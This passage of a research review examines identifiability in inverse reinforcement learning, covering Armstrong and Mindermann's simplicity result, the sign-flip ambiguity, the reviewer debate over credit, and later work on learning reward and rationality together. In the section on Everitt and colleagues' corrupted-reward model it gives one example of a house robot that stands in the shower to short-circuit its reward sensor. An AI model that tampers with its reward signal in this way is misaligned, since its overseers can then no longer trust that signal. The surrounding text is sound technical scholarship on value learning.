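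Kokotajlo's charge is fair, because Armstrong's argument works only if the last term is large, which is the point in dispute. The failure to find a simple route is weak evidence, because nobody has ever examined the shortest program for a person's behaviour, and a short program can be extremely hard to find. But Kokotajlo gave no positive reason to accept the hypothesis. He expected the simplest account of a human mind to have many components and not to divide neatly into a planner and a reward. That makes the conjecture plausible but unproved.

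The NeurIPS reviewer had found the same gap. The submitted version stated the published conjecture as a theorem, and its proof assumed that describing the policy together with the biases takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone. This assumes that Kokotajlo's hypothesis is false. The reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified and thought the 5 looked contrived, but found the explanation in the author response convincing and raised the score.

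*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that simplicity biases are insufficient "in general" to recover an agent's true preferences. The claim is correct and doesn't depend on the conjecture. In the two-state example, a perfectly rational agent with the reward (1, −1) and a perfectly anti-rational one with (−1, 1) behave identically, so any rule based only on behaviour and simplicity must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. The conjecture concerns humans in particular, and for them the question is open.

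The answer may also depend on what the learner already knows. Armstrong remarked in the same exchange that splitting behaviour into preferences and rationality is simple for anyone who has a human theory of mind and complex for anyone who lacks one. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to prior knowledge in this way. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has memorised the play needs only its title to reproduce it. A learner with a detailed model of how people judge one another might likewise need only a short program for the intended pair. But that model would then supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, meaning one about reward or rationality that observation alone cannot provide.

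### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also argued that the 2018 argument proves too much: if degenerate solutions of near-minimal complexity discredit Occam's razor for preferences, they should discredit it for physics too. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This equation also has degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be empty and the laws could specify all of E, or the initial conditions could contain all of E and the laws could do nothing. Either solution is at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

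Armstrong gives a fuller answer in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, where he imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The angel theory may be less probable than general relativity, but no observation will ever change the odds between them. This hardly matters, because a physicist could use either theory to make predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but a machine that maximises one set of preferences may act very differently from one that maximises the other.

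Kokotajlo objected that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different. If the only law is that E happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would apparently have been harmless. A degenerate physics could therefore be dangerous too. But physicists can often check such answers by setting up new initial conditions and watching what follows. Observing behaviour cannot settle the sign flip, because the two pairs predict the same choices in every environment.

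The comparison with physics therefore fails for the sign flip, and Armstrong is right that a wrong choice does more harm when the subject is preferences. But the harm from an error is not evidence that simplicity leads to it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* also asserts that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that humans are always fully rational. This claim is a form of the conjecture, and the angel example does not support it.

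### Adding obvious assumptions

Simplicity is not the only reason to reject a degenerate reward. The commenter who made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves wanted to show that one ordinary choice already rules out such rewards. That choice does count against −R_π, which ranks making the sandwich lowest, and against the zero reward, which ranks all actions equally, but it cannot count against R_π, which rewards whatever the agent did.

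Armstrong worried that many of the remaining rewards are simpler than the right one. He argued that by the time someone has excluded them all, they have defined the right reward by hand. The commenter answered that each test discards large numbers of rewards at once, and compared giving up because Occam's razor fails to deciding that an equation must be very hard to solve because zero is not a solution.

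Which of them is right depends on how far the intended pair's complexity is above the minimum, which Conjecture 9 doesn't specify. If each test halves the probability of the wrong rewards, ten tests improve the odds of the right one by a factor of about 1,000, which makes up for 10 bits of extra complexity. A few sensible assumptions could be enough if the gap is only 10 bits, but Armstrong's description is accurate if it is a million.

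The commenter then proposed a scoring rule. It raises a planner-reward pair's score if the policy matches a set of good and bad examples of human behaviour, raises it further if the reward itself ranks the good examples above the bad ones, and subtracts penalties for the complexity of the planner and the reward. R_π matches the examples perfectly, so only the penalty on the reward can exclude it, but too heavy a penalty brings back the zero reward, as in Ng and Russell's 2000 heuristic. Armstrong suspected that such assumptions would look harder to state once someone tried. He added that he wanted to find assumptions that would make inverse reinforcement learning work, not to abandon it.

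## How reviewers and later researchers divided the credit

The three NeurIPS reviewers had to judge how much of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission was new. None of them mentions Ng and Russell in the published reviews.

Reviewer 1 came closest to objecting that the paper only repeats an old result, writing that "ambiguity in the reward function is a well known problem" and that the usual regularisation techniques do not guarantee the true reward. But the reviewer accepted that at least some of the ambiguity might come from trade-offs between planner and reward, and called the work "somewhat original" within machine learning. The main complaint was about usefulness. Reviewer 1 thought that existing methods perform well enough, and that the paper made strong claims about people without any human experiments and offered few solutions.

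Reviewer 2 called the paper's originality excellent and thought it gave a theoretical reason to keep modelling human biases. Only Reviewer 3 named an earlier source for a particular theorem, noting that a 2017 paper on corrupted rewards by Everitt and colleagues already contained the no-free-lunch theorem. Reviewer 3 identified the "novel and important insight" as the finding that simplicity priors do not help.

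Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier setting was "unrelated to reward inference". Reviewer 3 disagreed and advised them to put less weight on the no-free-lunch theorem and more on simplicity. The published paper is close to what the reviewer wanted. The submission had its own proof of the theorem, but in the final version Armstrong and Mindermann credit the regret bound to Everitt and colleagues and call the simplicity result their main one.

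### A corrupted reward and an unknown planner

In Everitt and colleagues' model, a corruption function C turns the true reward R into the observed reward R̂, so that C(R) = R̂. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum whatever the true reward is. Replacing C with a planner p and R̂ with a policy π gives p(R) = π.

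Much else carries over. If every state is like the shower, the observed reward does not depend on the true one, just as the indifferent planner's policy does not depend on its reward. The proof of the regret bound also uses the sign flip, reversing each reward and adjusting the corruption function to match. Reviewer 3 was also right about the paper's subject. One of its opening examples is a machine that misreads a supervisor's action and concludes that the supervisor wants to stay in a certain state.

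The 2017 theorem as stated doesn't cover planners, because a corruption function works on one state at a time and even the optimal planner can't do that. In the two-state example, the planner has to compare R₁ with R₂ to decide where to send the agent. The theorem's proof still applies to planners, since it only requires that every function in the class have a mirror image in the class.

Another difference matters more for Ng and Russell's share of the credit. A learner who knows that nothing has corrupted the reward can take the observed reward as the true one, but for a learner who knows that an agent is optimal, every reward in Ng and Russell's triangle remains possible. Everitt and colleagues anticipated the 2018 regret bound, but their setting therefore does not contain the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described in 2000. Ng and Russell's theorem, in turn, does not imply the bound, because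 it holds the planner fixed.

### Joint inference before 2018

Armstrong and Mindermann presented their result as a third kind of unidentifiability, in addition to the representational and experimental kinds that Amin and Singh had distinguished. They cited earlier work that treated both preferences and biases as unknown, and did not claim to be the first to do so.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is one example. Its agents walk around a grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. An optimal agent who wanted donuts would have gone to a nearer donut shop, and one who wanted the café would have kept walking. But her route makes sense if she overvalues immediate pleasures and doesn't foresee that she will give in.

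Evans and colleagues put a prior on the agent's utilities, its beliefs, how steeply it discounts the future, whether it foresees its own lapses, and how noisy its choices are, then used Bayes' rule to update all of these from the agent's movements. In one test, the agent chose donuts in two episodes out of three, and the model still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Using a model without time inconsistency, they inferred that the agent preferred donuts. When they asked 120 people to explain routes like Alice's, the explanations that people rated highest also involved temptation.

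So joint uncertainty about preferences and rationality was not new in 2018. But Evans and colleagues could make progress only because they allowed so few kinds of agent. Their noise parameter runs from zero, where the agent chooses at random, to infinity, where it maximises perfectly. A negative value would describe an agent that tends to choose what it likes least, so excluding negative values rules out the sign flip before any data arrive. Theorem 1 describes what happens without such limits.

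Economists had treated part of the planner as unknown even earlier. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) credit Hotz and Miller (1993) and Rust (1994) with showing that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. In the two-state example, a randomised policy supplies two numbers, the probability of action 1 in each state. These cannot determine the nine unknowns, which are four rewards (one for each state and action), four beliefs about where the actions lead, and a discount factor.

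Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs as part of the planner, so this work is closer to theirs than Ng and Russell's is. The economists still assumed that people maximise something, and they added further assumptions to get an answer, often that people's beliefs are correct or that the reward of one action in each state is already known. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption about reward is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people would do after a change in policy. Sometimes an assumption about reward is easy to accept. For example, researchers could infer what professional tennis players believe about their serves because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win the game.

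### Solving one problem without the other

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, resolve most of the ambiguity about the reward while keeping the planner fixed. Their result is a test of whether the 2018 problem only restates the 2000 problem, because if it does, a solution to one should also solve the other.

Their agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, which is a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. The learner knows λ, the discount factor γ, the transition probabilities T and the whole policy. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v that gives a number to each state, exactly one reward produces the policy and has v as its value function:

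f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The policy says nothing about v, so the learner is missing one number for each state.

In the two-state example, let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. It then chooses action 1 about 71% of the time. An agent that gets 0.9 for taking action 1 in either state, and 0 for action 2, behaves identically. The first agent wants to be in state 1, whereas the second likes the action itself, much as an agent with the degenerate reward R_π does.

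A second discount factor separates them. If γ falls to 0.5, the first agent cares less about where it will be next and chooses action 1 only 62% of the time. The second agent stays at 71%. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward fix that reward, up to an added constant, if the two decision problems are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

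can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is constant. (The tildes mark the second problem.) Otherwise, the same change to the reward could go unnoticed in both. The two-state example meets the condition whenever the discount factors differ. It also meets it if γ stays the same, as long as it is above zero, and the two actions swap destinations.

Amin and Singh needed a series of specially designed environments to do something similar for an optimal agent. Two environments are enough here because the agent makes mistakes, and how often it takes the worse action shows how much worse that action is. An optimal agent's choices never show this.

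All this depends on knowing how the mistakes arise. The theorem allows for the case where no reward fits both policies, which would show that the learner had assumed the wrong planner. But this check would not catch the sign flip, which Amin and Singh's procedure also failed to rule out. If the agent had the reward −f and the reversed planner, the learner would find a perfect fit and report f, getting every preference backwards. The method can therefore remove nearly all of the ambiguity described in Ng and Russell (2000) without reducing this part of the ambiguity described in Armstrong and Mindermann (2018).

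Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly separate partial identifiability, where several rewards fit the behaviour under a given model of how the agent chooses, from misspecification, where that model is wrong. When they review earlier work, they place Ng and Russell under partial identifiability and Armstrong and Mindermann under misspecification. They describe the 2018 paper as a study of learning the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of data, and they single out its degenerate solutions under a bias towards simplicity. Reviewer 3 had a similar view of what was new in the paper.

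Skalse and Abate characterise how far an agent's behaviour leaves its reward ambiguous, both for optimal agents and for two kinds of noisy ones. They also show that Ng and Russell's analysis misses some of this ambiguity because it lets rewards depend only on the current state. Suppose, for example, an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching the first and 0 for reaching the second has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for reaching either, so the two reward schemes produce the same policy. The schemes stop being equivalent if the probabilities change.

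Their result on misspecification concerns Boltzmann rationality, the common assumption that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. *Supervised Reward Inference* summarises an earlier version of the result, in which a learner that makes this assumption will find the right optimal policies only if the real agent takes optimal actions most frequently. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, an example Evans and colleagues mention, breaks this condition. More data would only make the learner more confident that the person wants to smoke.

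It is less clear how much harm a slightly wrong model does. *Supervised Reward Inference* also cites a 2023 paper by Hong and colleagues, who showed that in some problems with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward's parameters. Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by the ordinary distance between two rewards, because that distance can be large even when one reward is just a rescaling of the other.

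### Learning the planner

An obvious response to a wrong model is to learn the model from data, which Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 with a neural network that imitates a planning algorithm. In the simpler of their two methods, the network trains on tasks where the learner has both the reward and the agent's policy, until it can predict the policy from the reward. The learner then holds the network fixed and adjusts a candidate reward until the network's prediction matches a new policy.

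Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss from this was much larger than the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. This was a practical problem, so it isn't evidence for or against Theorem 1. The method avoids the theorem by starting with rewards that someone has supplied.

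*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops the planner and trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. It scores close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, which suggests that their difficulty lay in the differentiable planner. The new method still needs examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, which are not available for someone's deepest preferences, and the people it later observes must behave like those in the examples.

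### Reward and rationality together in 2025 and 2026

Recent work that tries to infer both preferences and rationality from behaviour usually reduces rationality to a single number. Even estimating that number is not yet routine. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, leaves it to future work, but does test what happens when the number is wrong, using simulated experts that range from random to optimal. Slightly underestimating an expert's rationality seemed to do less harm than overestimating it.

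Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, do infer the temperature τ, the number that sets how random players' choices are, in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The players choose better actions more often, but only the ratio of payoffs to temperature affects their choices. If the better of two actions has a payoff 1 higher than the other, a player at a temperature of 1 chooses it 73% of the time. A player at a temperature of 10 chooses it equally often if its payoff is 10 higher. So if the payoff parameters θ and the temperature τ fit the observed choices, kθ and kτ fit them equally well for any positive k.

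Virk and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing the size of θ in advance. They prove that the players' behaviour then determines both θ and τ exactly when the players do not choose all their actions equally often and the payoff features affect their choices in ways that the learner can tell apart. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative importance of the features is still estimated correctly.

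They distinguish their problem, a missing scale, from the one Cao and colleagues solved, a missing value function. A missing scale is also a much smaller gap than the one in Theorem 1. Setting k to −1 would give players who favour their worst actions in a game with reversed payoffs, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's sign flip. The assumption that temperatures are positive excludes this. Fixing the size of θ doesn't, because θ and −θ are the same size.

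Stuart Russell returned to the subject in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored. He and his colleagues mention that inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover the exact reward, and separately call its assumption of near-optimal behaviour "a big limitation". The agent they study starts out ignorant and improves, like someone who tries different kinds of film before settling on thrillers.

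If the observer knows only that the agent's average regret shrinks to zero, a simple rule finds good actions. When there is only one state, the observer guesses a reward that favours whatever the agent did last. Acting on these guesses gives a total regret at most 1 higher than the agent's own. But no rule can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the agent values its other options, however long the observer watches. If the agent instead approaches Boltzmann rationality, and the observer knows its noise level and the sum of the rewards, the observer can work out those values from how often the agent chooses each option.

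Relaxing optimality doesn't remove the older ambiguity either. Kim and colleagues replace perfect rationality with a declared limit on each demonstrator's losses, but they note that a constant reward still satisfies all their constraints. Like Ng and Russell, they have to add a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.
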